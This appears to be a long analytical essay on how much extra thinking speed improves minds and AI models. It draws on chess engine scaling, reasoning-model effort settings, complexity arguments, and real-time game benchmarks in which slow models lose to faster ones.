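Braun counts searches instead of seconds because, with a fixed number of searches, faster hardware only makes the program finish sooner. The results therefore form a returns curve measured in steps, as Q(n) requires, but not all the steps are serial. At the two largest settings, the program ran 4 or 16 searches at a time, and searches that run together can't use one another's results. Each rating comes from a 100-game match and has a margin of error of around 50 points either way.

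Gains of this size can cover much of the range of human ability. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* describes more than 110,000 games between engines limited to a set number of positions per move. According to its estimates, Stockfish needs fewer than 1,000 positions per move to beat an average club player and fewer than 100,000 to match the best humans. Beyond that, each doubling of the number of positions adds less strength, until the gain is close to zero.

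Stockfish's developers ran another set of tests. *Useful data* reports a 1,000-game match between two copies of Stockfish, one with eight times as much time as the other. The copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434, a lead of 218 Elo points, or about 73 for each doubling of time. The developers also tested small speed-ups of the program. Running 1 per cent faster gained 2.1 points in games with ten seconds a player, but only 1.4 in games with a minute, both with a little time added for each move.

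Studies of progress over decades find similar gains but are harder to interpret. Thompson and colleagues compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, again about 73 for each doubling. In Go, the figure was 246 points. These gains show less sign of shrinking than Komodo's, but later programs usually had better methods as well as more computing power, so the comparison can't isolate the value of more thinking by the same program.

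Thompson and colleagues found that in weather forecasting, as in games, computing power had to grow exponentially to produce steady gains. A tenfold increase improved temperature forecasts three days ahead by about a third of a degree. Supercomputers do much of this work in parallel, however, so the result is better evidence about the value of total computation than about the value of serial speed.

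### Human players and the clock

Comparing how well people play chess with more and less time on the clock could reveal part of the curve of human returns to thinking time, even though no human player can think a thousand times faster.

Comparing a player's quick moves with slow ones wouldn't show how much thinking helps, because players choose how long to think. They tend to spend more time on difficult positions, where they are also more likely to go wrong, so their slow moves can be worse than their fast ones even if the extra thinking didn't make them worse. But in Gonçalves's model, people may also decide quickly when a position is so difficult that more thought seems pointless.

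Researchers therefore have to measure the difficulty of a position separately. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) does this with the chess engine Stockfish. It measures a position's complexity by how many positions the engine has to examine to reach a set search depth, and the uncertainty of the choice by the gap between the best move and the second best. It uses the time left on a player's clock to represent how much the player gives up by thinking longer. Researchers can then compare decisions of similar difficulty made under different time pressure.

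The experiment with the lights used a cleaner method because it imposed a time limit, so people who found the task hard couldn't take longer. Accuracy fell sharply when the time was cut modestly. But the experiment covers only a few seconds of thought, and it gives no reason to expect a similar gain from a thousand times as many steps. The engines are a better guide to long searches, at least in chess, but people don't search the way engines do, so the number of points they gain per doubling could be quite different.

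### Reasoning models at different effort settings

Many reasoning language models now have an effort setting, which is similar to a chess clock. It controls how much working they tend to write before they answer. Changing it doesn't change the number of tokens per second, so k stays at 1, but it does change t, the time the model spends thinking, and therefore the number of steps.

These settings still show how extra speed could affect quality, because k and t have the same effect on n. Suppose a model writes ten times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort. If it ran ten times faster, it could finish high-effort work in the time that low effort takes now. The customer would gain the difference in quality between the two settings without waiting longer.

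More thinking improves the scores of Grok 4.7, a model from xAI, only modestly. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines the results of several tests, it scores 42 at low effort and 46 at both high and extra-high effort. With a large enough speed-up, someone using low effort could switch to high effort and gain four points without waiting longer. Someone already using high effort would gain nothing on this index from more thinking, and would do better to use the speed-up to get the same answers sooner.

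Two equal scores aren't enough to establish that 46 is the model's ceiling. An effort setting doesn't fix the number of steps, and the model can stop early on any question. If it wrote hardly any more at extra-high effort than at high effort, the equal scores would show little about the value of more thought. In a combined index, losses on some tests can also cancel out gains on others. A proper returns curve would plot the score on each kind of task against the number of tokens the model wrote, much as Braun plotted chess strength against searches.

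### When returns curves cross

Two minds can benefit from extra time at very different rates, so a comparison at one time limit may not hold at another. In *RE-Bench* (2024), the research organisation METR gave the same machine-learning research tasks to human experts and to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. With a total of two hours for each task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents.

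The agents outperformed the experts at two hours, but the experts were ahead at 32 hours because their performance started lower and kept improving for longer. A test at only one of those time limits would therefore have given a misleading picture of which group were the better researchers. If the work consisted only of thinking, speeding up both groups 16 times would have let each do 32 hours' worth of work in two hours, and the experts would have clearly beaten the agents at the two-hour mark.

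Three features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. The 32 hours were a total across several attempts, with only the best result counted, so they don't measure one continuous line of thought. Much of that time was spent running code, which a faster mind would still have had to wait for. The agents also relied on language models from 2024, so the experiment doesn't show where, or whether, the curves would cross now.

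Chess engines show a similar difference in returns without these complications. *Useful data* reports how much more time Stockfish 14 needs to play as well as the later Stockfish 17. The speed-up the older version needs grows as the newer one gets more time. When Stockfish 17 has ten seconds for a game, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long. When Stockfish 17 has a minute, the developers estimate that Stockfish 14 needs about 16 times as long, and in their matches it was still behind with eight times as long.

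## Where speed cannot make up for quality

If a mind's returns curve levels off at a ceiling, c, below what a task requires, no speed-up will be enough. Vinge evidently suspected that his sped-up dog would have such a ceiling. One side of an imagined debate in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) similarly argues that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably "still never understand linear algebra, even in a million years". A millionfold speed-up would fit those million years into one calendar year without changing the outcome.

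No one has sped up an animal's brain, so these are only intuitions. An argument from the theory of computation seems to contradict them.

### Could a slow thinker simulate a genius?

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape by following fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. According to the Church-Turing thesis, it can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can. That seems to include the laws of physics, and therefore whatever happens in a brain. A person with a pencil can follow the machine's rules too, so with enough time and paper, a person of ordinary ability could compute whatever a genius computes, and they would differ only in speed. Yudkowsky finds a version of this idea in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, where a "General Intelligence Theorem" holds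 that any mind at the human level can think anything thinkable.

Yudkowsky replies by imagining someone who cannot learn linear algebra but is immortal and never bored. This person could use an endless paper tape to simulate the mathematician John von Neumann, reputed to be the cleverest person who ever lived. They still wouldn't understand linear algebra, because their own brain, unlike the tape, would contain nothing suited to representing it. Yudkowsky adds that an immortal mouse would also count as a universal computer, so being one takes little ability. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the same point about an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. Any understanding it gained of human civilisation would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

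This reply matters less if we only care about getting the answer. Someone who needs the result of a calculation could read it off the tape, whether or not the person with the pencil understood it. The person and the tape together would be as capable as von Neumann, but slower.

A more damaging reply is that the person must first know which program to run. In an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one reader imagined giving a monkey an extremely fast universal computer. The monkey would know that it wanted bananas but not how to use the computer to get them. In Yudkowsky's example, someone has to put a description of von Neumann's brain on the tape before the simulation can start, and all of the quality of the simulated reasoning comes from that description.

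The simulation would also take far too long. On Erdil's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for the brain, a person doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thought. Even if that person ran a million times faster, each second of thought would still take about 32 years to simulate.

### Trial and error

A mind that doesn't know the right procedure might still find it by luck. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a chance p of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

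1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 459 give 99 per cent. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, 100 attempts will almost certainly fail, but a mind running a thousand times faster could make 100,000 attempts in the same time and would have a nearly 10 per cent chance of succeeding. As a rough rule, a thousandfold speed-up puts solutions that are a thousand times rarer within reach. If the chance per attempt is zero, more attempts do not help.

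The mind must also be able to recognise a correct answer. If it can't, it has no way to choose between its 100 candidate answers, and one picked at random is right 1 per cent of the time, the same as if it had tried only once.

Often a mind can recognise success, but not reliably. Suppose it accepts every right answer, also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, and stops at the first answer it accepts. The chance that this answer is right is

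p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so a faster mind stops sooner but is no more likely to be right. With p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, it is right only 17 per cent of the time. Reducing f to 0.001 raises this to 91 per cent. Speed is therefore most useful where answers are easy to check, as with a combination lock or a formal proof, and least useful where judging an answer is as hard as finding it.

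Real attempts are rarely independent. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes small changes to its best candidates and keeps the improvements, can get stuck at a design that every small change makes worse. A much better design may exist, but the algorithm is very unlikely to reach it, even after a million more generations.

### Missing concepts

One reason p might be zero is that the mind cannot represent the answer. Yudkowsky thinks that people have this problem too, though less severely than chimpanzees. He thinks a fully general mind could quickly give itself suitable concepts for almost any solvable problem, and that humans fall short of this. He concedes that people seem able to grasp every future technology they can currently imagine, but he doesn't consider this strong evidence, because a technology they couldn't grasp would be hard to imagine.

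Vinge expected any mind of fixed capacity to run out of new thoughts. Within several thousand years, he thought, it would be going over the same thoughts again and again, like a "repeating tape loop". A mind running at a thousand times normal speed would reach that point in a few years of outside time.

But human history gives reason to doubt that missing concepts are always a permanent limit. No one in ancient Rome knew linear algebra, and the people who later invented it had much the same brains as the Romans but centuries more mathematics to build on. A human-level mind running very fast might make similar progress in a short time, if it could keep records and stay interested. Chimpanzees have shown no sign of being able to develop mathematics this way, so the fast chimpanzee is a poor guide to what a fast human could do, even if the claim about chimpanzees is right.

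### Missing information

A person cannot work out a stranger's birthday by thinking longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested whether language models have the same limit. The researchers gave 14 reasoning models three sets of factual questions, with no access to outside sources, and varied how long the models reasoned. For some models they changed an effort setting or a token budget, and for others they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop.

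Most models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning at greater length. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but answered almost the same number of questions correctly. Google's two Gemini 2.5 models improved by over six percentage points on one set of questions when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the smaller budget often cut them off before they had finished. Raising the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain on that set.

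Longer reasoning often led to more wrong answers, because models attempted questions they would have declined after shorter reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, 95 per cent of the new errors on one question set came from such attempts. In one case, it first guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details and became "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong.

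Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit on what thinking alone can achieve with arbitrary facts. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and that training has given the model I bits of information about which one is right. However long it thinks, its chance of error is at least

1 − (I + 1) / log<sub>2</sub> m.

If the model has one bit of information about which of 1,024 possible answers is right, it must be wrong at least 80 per cent of the time. This limit doesn't apply to a sum or a chess problem, where the answer follows from the question and the only difficulty is working it out.

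Longer reasoning can help again once a model can look things up. When GPT-5 mini had a search tool, longer reasoning raised its accuracy on difficult research questions from 41.2 to 53.0 per cent and halved the number of wrong answers. Without the tool, its accuracy did not change even when it used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens. A faster mind with a search tool could make more searches, though it would have to wait for the results.

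### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

On some tasks, more reasoning makes a model perform worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed questions to produce this effect in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In the simplest, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, then reads up to five irrelevant pieces of mathematics or code, and must say how many fruits it has, which is always two.

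The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In controlled tests, they asked the model to think either more or less. In natural tests, they collected five answers to each question without mentioning length, then compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it answered with little or no reasoning. When it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent with mathematical distractions and to about 80 per cent with code distractions. In the natural test with five mathematical distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70 per cent for its shortest answers to 30 per cent for its longest. In their written reasoning, models considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractions.

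Familiar puzzles caused similar mistakes. One question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asks only how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and began a complicated calculation. Adding irrelevant sentences made OpenAI's o3 more accurate on such questions, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

In another test, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

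A model that is already confused may write more, so the natural tests have the same weakness as comparing a chess player's quick and slow moves. The controlled tests are better evidence of what extra steps do, and their results are more mixed. In the natural tests on logic puzzles, longer answers from Opus 4, o3 and R1 were less accurate. In the controlled tests, Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered as it reasoned more, while o3 improved on the largest puzzles. o3 also improved with more reasoning when the distractions were code. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

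*Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* (Mühlbacher, 2026) reports smaller declines on more realistic work. Mühlbacher's company FutureSearch, which sells AI research tools, tested models on over 150 web research tasks.

| Model | Score at low effort | Score at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 54.9% | 54.8% |
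| Claude 4.6 Opus | 53.1% | 55.0% |

With so few tasks, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The effort setting is also a poor measure of how much a model thought, since Claude 4.5 Opus finished sooner at high effort than at low. The results suggest that these models gained little from extra effort on this kind of work, but not that it harmed them.

When longer reasoning lowers accuracy, better training may fix the problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound recordings. At first, its accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning got longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as right answers, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5 per cent. A version with an added penalty for overthinking reached 77.1 per cent with only about 35 to 40 tokens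 of reasoning.

Speed alone doesn't make a mind worse off, even when reasoning for too many steps lowers accuracy. If accuracy is highest after 40 steps, the faster mind gets there sooner and can stop. It does worse only if it doesn't notice that it should stop and uses the extra speed to keep going.

### Slips and systematic errors

Longer reasoning also gives more chances for mistakes. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of error, and a single error spoils the result. It will be right only 0.6 per cent of the time (0.95<sup>100</sup>).

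A faster mind can largely solve this problem by checking its work. If it does each step three times and takes the majority answer, the chance of error per step falls to about 0.7 per cent, and the calculation is right 48 per cent of the time. Doing each step five times raises this to 89 per cent. A mind that is five times faster can therefore make an almost hopeless calculation fairly reliable without taking longer.

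As with noisy evidence, repeating a calculation doesn't help if the same mistake comes up every time. Someone who believes that seven times eight is 54 will write 54 however many times they redo the problem. To correct the mistake, they need a different way of checking, such as adding up seven eights, or someone else to point it out.

### The exchange rate between speed and method

Suppose you have to divide 60 people into two teams so that no two enemies are on the same team. The obvious method is to try every possible division. Each extra person doubles the number of divisions, so 60 people can be divided in about 10<sup>18</sup> ways. At a thousand divisions a second, trying them all would take more than 36 million years.

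A better method is to put one person in the first team, all of that person's enemies in the second, all of their enemies in the first, and so on. When there are no more enemies to place, you start again with anyone who doesn't yet have a team. If two enemies end up on the same team, no solution exists. There are only 1,770 pairs of people, so even checking one pair a second takes about half an hour.

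If a method's work doubles with each extra element, running it k times faster lets it handle log<sub>2</sub> k more elements in the same time. A thousandfold speed-up therefore adds about 10 elements, and a millionfold speed-up adds about 20. Speed helps much more when the work grows more slowly.

| How the work grows with the number of elements, m | What a thousandfold speed-up allows |
|---|---|
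| In proportion to m | 1,000 times as many elements |
| With m<sup>2</sup> | About 32 times as many |
| With m<sup>3</sup> | 10 times as many |
| Doubles with each element | About 10 more elements |
| Grows tenfold with each element | 3 more elements |

Extra speed shortens every task by the same factor, while a better method can make one task easy without helping with others. But a better method may not exist. With three teams instead of two, no one has found a method that avoids exponential growth in time in the hardest cases.

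But a fast mind could spend some of its time looking for a better method than trying divisions. If it found one, its speed would have indirectly improved the quality of its reasoning. This is another case of trial and error, so the mind needs some chance of thinking of the method and some way to recognise that it works.

### Bounded optimality

A program can be correct in principle but too slow to be useful. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. They call this "calculative rationality", meaning that the program eventually returns the choice that would have been best when it began thinking.

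They propose judging a program by how well it does on the machine that runs it. Let V(l, M, E) be the value that program l achieves on machine M in environment E. A program l* is bounded-optimal if

V(l*, M, E) ≥ V(l, M, E)

for every program l that the machine can run. Any delay counts against a program to the extent that it leads to worse results in that environment.

The best program for a machine can depend on the machine's speed. A slow chess computer may do best with simple rules of thumb, while a fast one should search many moves ahead. A mind that was bounded-optimal at normal speed may no longer be so after a thousandfold speed-up, because it still has habits suited to a slow thinker, such as giving up early on hard problems.

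Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant differences in speed. Let kM be the same machine running k times faster. A program l meets the standard if some constant k makes

V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l*, M, E)

for all problems above a certain size, where l* is the best program for each size. The same k has to work for all of these problems, however large they get.

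Two methods differ in quality, and not just in speed, if no fixed speed-up always closes the gap between them. A program that uses the same method as another but wastes two steps out of every three differs only in speed, because running it three times faster always closes the gap. In the team problem, trying every division takes about 1.4 billion times as much work as the better method for 40 people and about 650 trillion times as much for 60, so no fixed speed-up is enough. Stockfish 14 and 17 also seem to differ in quality, at least over the range the developers tested, because the older version needed a larger speed-up to keep pace in longer games.

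The definition is less useful for deciding what is practical, because it doesn't depend on how large k has to be. Even a factor of 10<sup>50</sup> is a constant. The definition also can't be used to rank programs that play on an ordinary chessboard, because it concerns ever larger problems and the board has a fixed size.

### How far small gains and fast correction can go

If speed adds only ten more elements, even an extremely fast mind might achieve little. Yudkowsky describes a version of this argument in which exponentially more computing produces only steady gains, so an AI trying to improve itself soon stalls. He answers that human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so evolution didn't need exponentially more brain to produce much better thinking. But evolution also changed the brain's design, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of new methods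 than for the value of speed.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* challenges the argument more directly. Branwen points out that many problems are exponentially hard only if the answer has to be perfect. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a famous example, yet researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

He also argues that small advantages can have large effects, especially in competition. A horse that runs a fraction of a second faster wins the race. He compares the chess engine Komodo, rated 3,358, with the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2,882. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent in each game. If we treat this as its chance of winning, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Engines and people mostly earn their ratings against different opponents, so the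 exact figures are doubtful, but a small advantage in each game becomes a large one over a match. Ten extra elements could be decisive against a rival who can't manage them, but they wouldn't help a fast dog, which can't play the game at all.

Fast correction can also replace careful thought. Suppose a skilled controller removes 90 per cent of the remaining error in each cycle, while a crude one removes 10 per cent. The skilled controller needs two cycles to cut the error to 1 per cent of its starting value, and the crude one needs 44. If the crude controller runs 22 times as fast, they finish together, and if it runs any faster, it finishes first. One robot hand could keep a table-tennis ball bouncing with little more than fast cameras, fast motors and simple corrections.

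Some video game players slow a game down, try a sequence of moves, and rewind whenever it goes wrong. The resulting recordings are far faster than anyone could play live, and often exploit faults in the game that a live player couldn't use. But much of the advantage comes from rewinding. A fast mind in the real world couldn't undo a bad move, though it would have more time to choose each one.

Correction also depends on measuring the right thing. If a controller's sensor reads two centimetres too far to the left, a faster controller only reaches the wrong position sooner. A company that tests small changes to a website can improve the existing design quickly, but it may never find a better design that requires changing several parts at once.

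## What speed buys when there is a deadline

In the video game Snake, a player steers a snake towards food and loses if its head hits a wall or its own body. Suppose the player sees food to the left and takes a second to decide to turn. If the snake moves every two-thirds of a second, it will have moved by then, and a left turn that would have been right a second ago may now steer it into a wall.

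Most tests of language models avoid this problem because nothing changes while the model thinks. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, describe the reward in such a test as depending only on the action and on what the model had seen when it chose it. The time it spent thinking, Δ, makes no difference. If the world keeps moving, the total reward is instead

r = Σ R(a<sub>t+Δ</sub> | E<sub>t+Δ</sub>),

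where a is the action and E is the state of the world, both at the moment when the action takes effect. Thinking for longer may produce a better action, but it also gives the world more time to change.

### The best time to answer

A simple model shows how these two effects trade off, though its curves and numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that after thinking for time t, a mind has an answer of quality

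c(1 − e<sup>−μt</sup>).

Here c is the ceiling, and the rate μ is proportional to the mind's speed. Suppose also that delay shrinks the value of any answer by the same proportion every second, so that a fraction e<sup>−λt</sup> is left after time t. An answer at time t is then worth

V(t) = c(1 − e<sup>−μt</sup>)e<sup>−λt</sup>.

Early on, another second of thought adds more through quality than it loses through delay. Later it loses more than it adds. The best time to answer is where the two balance:

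t* = ln(1 + μ/λ) / μ.

The table uses c = 1 and a decay rate λ of 1 per minute, so an answer loses 63 per cent of its value every minute.

| μ/λ | Best time to answer | Quality at that time | Share of value left | Best attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 seconds | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 14 seconds | 0.91 | 79% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3 seconds | 0.99 | 95% | 0.95 |

The first tenfold speed-up nearly triples the value of the answer, and the second adds about a third. Another tenfold speed-up would add only 5 per cent.

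A faster mind does best here by using its extra speed both to answer sooner and to take more steps. The mind in the last row answers in a fifteenth of the time taken by the mind in the first row, yet takes almost seven times as many steps. Only the ratio μ/λ affects the best value, so if the world sped up as much as the mind did, the mind would gain nothing, as in Hutter's virtual world.

Suppose a second mind runs a hundred times faster than the one in the first row but has a ceiling of only 0.3. Which mind does better depends on how quickly answers lose their value.

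| Rate at which answers lose value | Slow mind, ceiling 1 | Fast mind, ceiling 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times faster | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 1 per minute, as above | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Ten times slower | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| A hundred times slower | 0.95 | 0.30 |

At the original decay rate, the fast mind wins narrowly. If the rate were only 20 per cent lower, the slow mind would win. At a rate a hundred times lower, accuracy is almost the only limit on performance, and speed barely helps the fast mind, which was already close to its ceiling.

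Under a hard deadline, by contrast, waiting carries no penalty until time runs out, so both minds should use all the time available. By then the fast mind will be at or near its ceiling of 0.3, so it wins only if the deadline comes before the slow mind reaches 0.3, which takes about 21 seconds.

### The same games on paused and live clocks

In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) used RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six types of video game, to measure how much delay hurts a model's performance. The games include Snake, Tetris, a Mario platform game and Bird, in which the player flaps through gaps between pipes. A model reads a text description of the game and chooses a legal action from a list. The game stops while the model thinks if the clock is paused, but on a live clock it continues under the last command until the model responds. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure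 progress towards a target, such as eating 85 pieces of food in Snake.

Pan and colleagues compared clocks using 60 of the tasks and two models. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, took about 19 seconds to respond. Jev, a "decision model" that scores the available actions instead of writing out its reasoning, took about half a second. The table gives each model's average score across the six types of game.

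| Clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Live | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Live, 1.5 times faster | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Live, 2 times faster | 1.5 | 6.6 |

With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in every type of game except River, a steering and shooting game. On the live clock it achieved almost nothing. Its typical response in Snake took 14 seconds, during which the snake moved 21 times. Faster clocks hardly lowered its scores because they were already so low.

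The two models also differ in their training and in how they choose an action, so the gap between them on the live clock doesn't measure speed alone. Comparing one model with itself on different clocks comes much closer to isolating the effect of time. Speeding up the environment is equivalent to slowing down the agent, so Jev's column shows roughly how the same model would do at different speeds. At half speed it would score 6.6 instead of 13.5, and if it could think instantly it would get the paused score of 28.3.

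By the same reasoning, GPT-6.1-sol would overtake Jev if both were fast enough, though it isn't clear how fast that is. A 14-fold speed-up, the most that OpenAI claims for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips, would cut a 19-second response to about 1.4 seconds, which is still nearly three times as long as Jev takes.

A formula from Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, separates the two effects. A system's actual performance is

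J = C − Λ,

where C is how well it would do without time pressure and Λ is what it loses through delay. GPT-6.1-sol's C was 15.5 points higher than Jev's. But it lost 42.3 points when the clock went live, while Jev lost 14.8. The extra loss of 27.5 points outweighed its advantage and left it 12 points behind.

### The fastest model is not the best

Pan and colleagues also tested 13 models on the live clock, including GPT-6.1-sol and Jev. No model scored above 16.62 on average.

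| Model | Average response time | Average live score |
|---|---|---|
| JevK5 4B | 0.25 seconds | 7.4 |
| StartLux 4B | 0.28 seconds | 12.2 |
| Jev | 0.52 seconds | 13.5 |
| Clef 27B | 0.65 seconds | 16.3 |
| StartLux 27B | 0.82 seconds | 16.6 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.60 seconds | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 7.72 seconds | 2.4 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 18.97 seconds | 1.5 |

The best scores come from models that are neither the fastest nor the slowest, as the illustration suggests. But the pattern is looser than the table implies, because the other five models also responded in under a second and none scored above 7.7. A quick response seems necessary for a good score in these games, but it is far from sufficient.

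Models that are even slightly too slow seem to do badly in Snake. StartLux 27B, a larger version of StartLux 4B, scored far better than the smaller model in Tetris, but only 2.4 in Snake, where the smaller model scored 21.5. The snake moves every 0.67 seconds. StartLux 27B typically took 0.86 seconds to respond, and StartLux 4B took 0.24. Slowness can't be the whole explanation, though, because better written instructions later raised the larger model's Snake score to 19.5.

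A simulation of rescue work gives similar results for more familiar models. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025), agents had to save valuable objects from fire, flood and wind. In the first test, the researchers froze the simulation while each agent thought; in the second, they let it keep running. The table shows the share of the objects' value that each agent saved, averaged across the three hazards.

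| Model | Time per decision | World frozen | World moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.5 seconds | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 seconds | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1 seconds | 0.49 | 0.07 |

GPT-3.5, by far the oldest of the three, went from last place to first. It had time for 11 actions on average, compared with only four for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A simple rule-based program that decided almost instantly saved 0.19, so it also beat Claude once the world was moving.

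### Slowing down one player in StarCraft

An earlier, smaller experiment varied only the player's speed. In 2024, an experimenter had GPT-3.5 play StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight in real time. GPT-3.5 read text summaries of the game and wrote lists of orders. It played against the weakest of the game's built-in computer opponents. The experimenter delayed GPT-3.5's responses by different amounts and ran ten games at each setting.

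| Time per response | Speed relative to normal | Wins out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 1 | 10 |
| 12 seconds | 1/2 | 10 |
| 18 seconds | 1/3 | 9 |
| 25 seconds | 1/4 | 7 |
| 31 seconds | 1/5 | 2 |
| 37 seconds | 1/6 | 0 |

The model was the same throughout, so delay alone took it from reliably winning to reliably losing. Halving its speed made no visible difference, perhaps because the opponent was so weak and because the game kept carrying out the model's listed orders while it thought. Most of the decline came between a third and a fifth of normal speed, though with only ten games at each setting, the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

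Even at normal speed, GPT-3.5 was badly short of time. The model won 11 of 20 games against a much stronger built-in opponent when earlier researchers paused the game to let it think, but none when the experimenter let the game run.

One objection to the experiment is that GPT-3.5 wasn't trained to play slowly. A player who can give orders only twice a minute should rely on automatic defences and long-term economic plans. A model trained to play at that pace might do much better, so the experiment may exaggerate how helpless a slow player has to be. This matters because the experimenter was interested in slowing AI down as a safety measure.

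StarCraft had already prompted a dispute about speed. In January 2019, the AI company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional players 5–0 each. DeepMind said that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents, and took about a third of a second to react. Critics replied that the average was misleading. In battles, AlphaStar acted in bursts far faster than a person could match, and almost every action was precise, whereas professionals' counts include many redundant clicks. If so, it may have won partly by controlling its soldiers faster rather than by planning better.

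DeepMind later limited AlphaStar to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It still ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players, so it didn't need inhuman bursts of actions to play very well. The result doesn't show how much those bursts contributed to the original victories, because DeepMind had also trained the program further and changed how it viewed the game.

### Trading accuracy for speed

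Kang and colleagues tested how much quality is worth giving up for speed when slower models are also better. They ran Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, in simulated stock trading and in Street Fighter, a fighting game, varying the model's size and the number of bits used to store each weight. They measured trading performance by daily returns and Street Fighter performance by ratings based on matches between the models.

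| Task | Weights | Average bits per weight | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 ms | +17.2% |
| Trading | 14 billion | 8 | 801 ms | +23.1% |
| Trading | 14 billion | 7.2 | 713 ms | +26.5% |
| Trading | 7 billion | 16 | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| Trading | 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −12.9% |
| Street Fighter | 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −0.4 |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 16 | 349 ms | 0.3 |
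| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 8 | 222 ms | 2.2 |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 6.8 | 195 ms | 6.0 |
| Street Fighter | 1.5 billion | 8 | 142 ms | −1.3 |

The largest model did best at trading, even though it was the slowest. In Street Fighter, where the strategy is simpler and a late punch usually misses, a model about a fifth of the size did best. The fastest model did poorly there too, partly because a fighter can complete only about five actions a second, so responding in less than 200 milliseconds brings no further advantage.

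Going from 16 bits to 8 usually has little effect on a model's answers, so it is close to running the same mind about 1.6 times faster. The 14-billion-weight model earned more at the higher speed, but the 7-billion-weight model lost more. A trader with poor judgement may lose money sooner by acting faster. The illustration with the two minds can't produce such a loss because it treats a bad answer as worth little or nothing, whereas a bad trade loses money.

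Compressing a model too far can also harm its judgement more than the extra speed helps. The 3-billion-weight model won 80 per cent of its Street Fighter matches against its own 16-bit version when it responded in 200 milliseconds. With heavier compression, it responded in 178 milliseconds but won only 12.5 per cent.

The trading figures are weak evidence about real financial markets, because Kang and colleagues' simulation used prices for two companies on a single day and included a rule that gave faster traders better prices. The comparison between tasks is more useful than the size of the returns.

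### Learning when to stop thinking

An agent can know how to play and still lose because it thinks for too long or too briefly. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two failures. An agent fails by action when it reasons badly and makes a losing move, and by inaction when the world changes before it moves, such as when a car hits it while it is still thinking.

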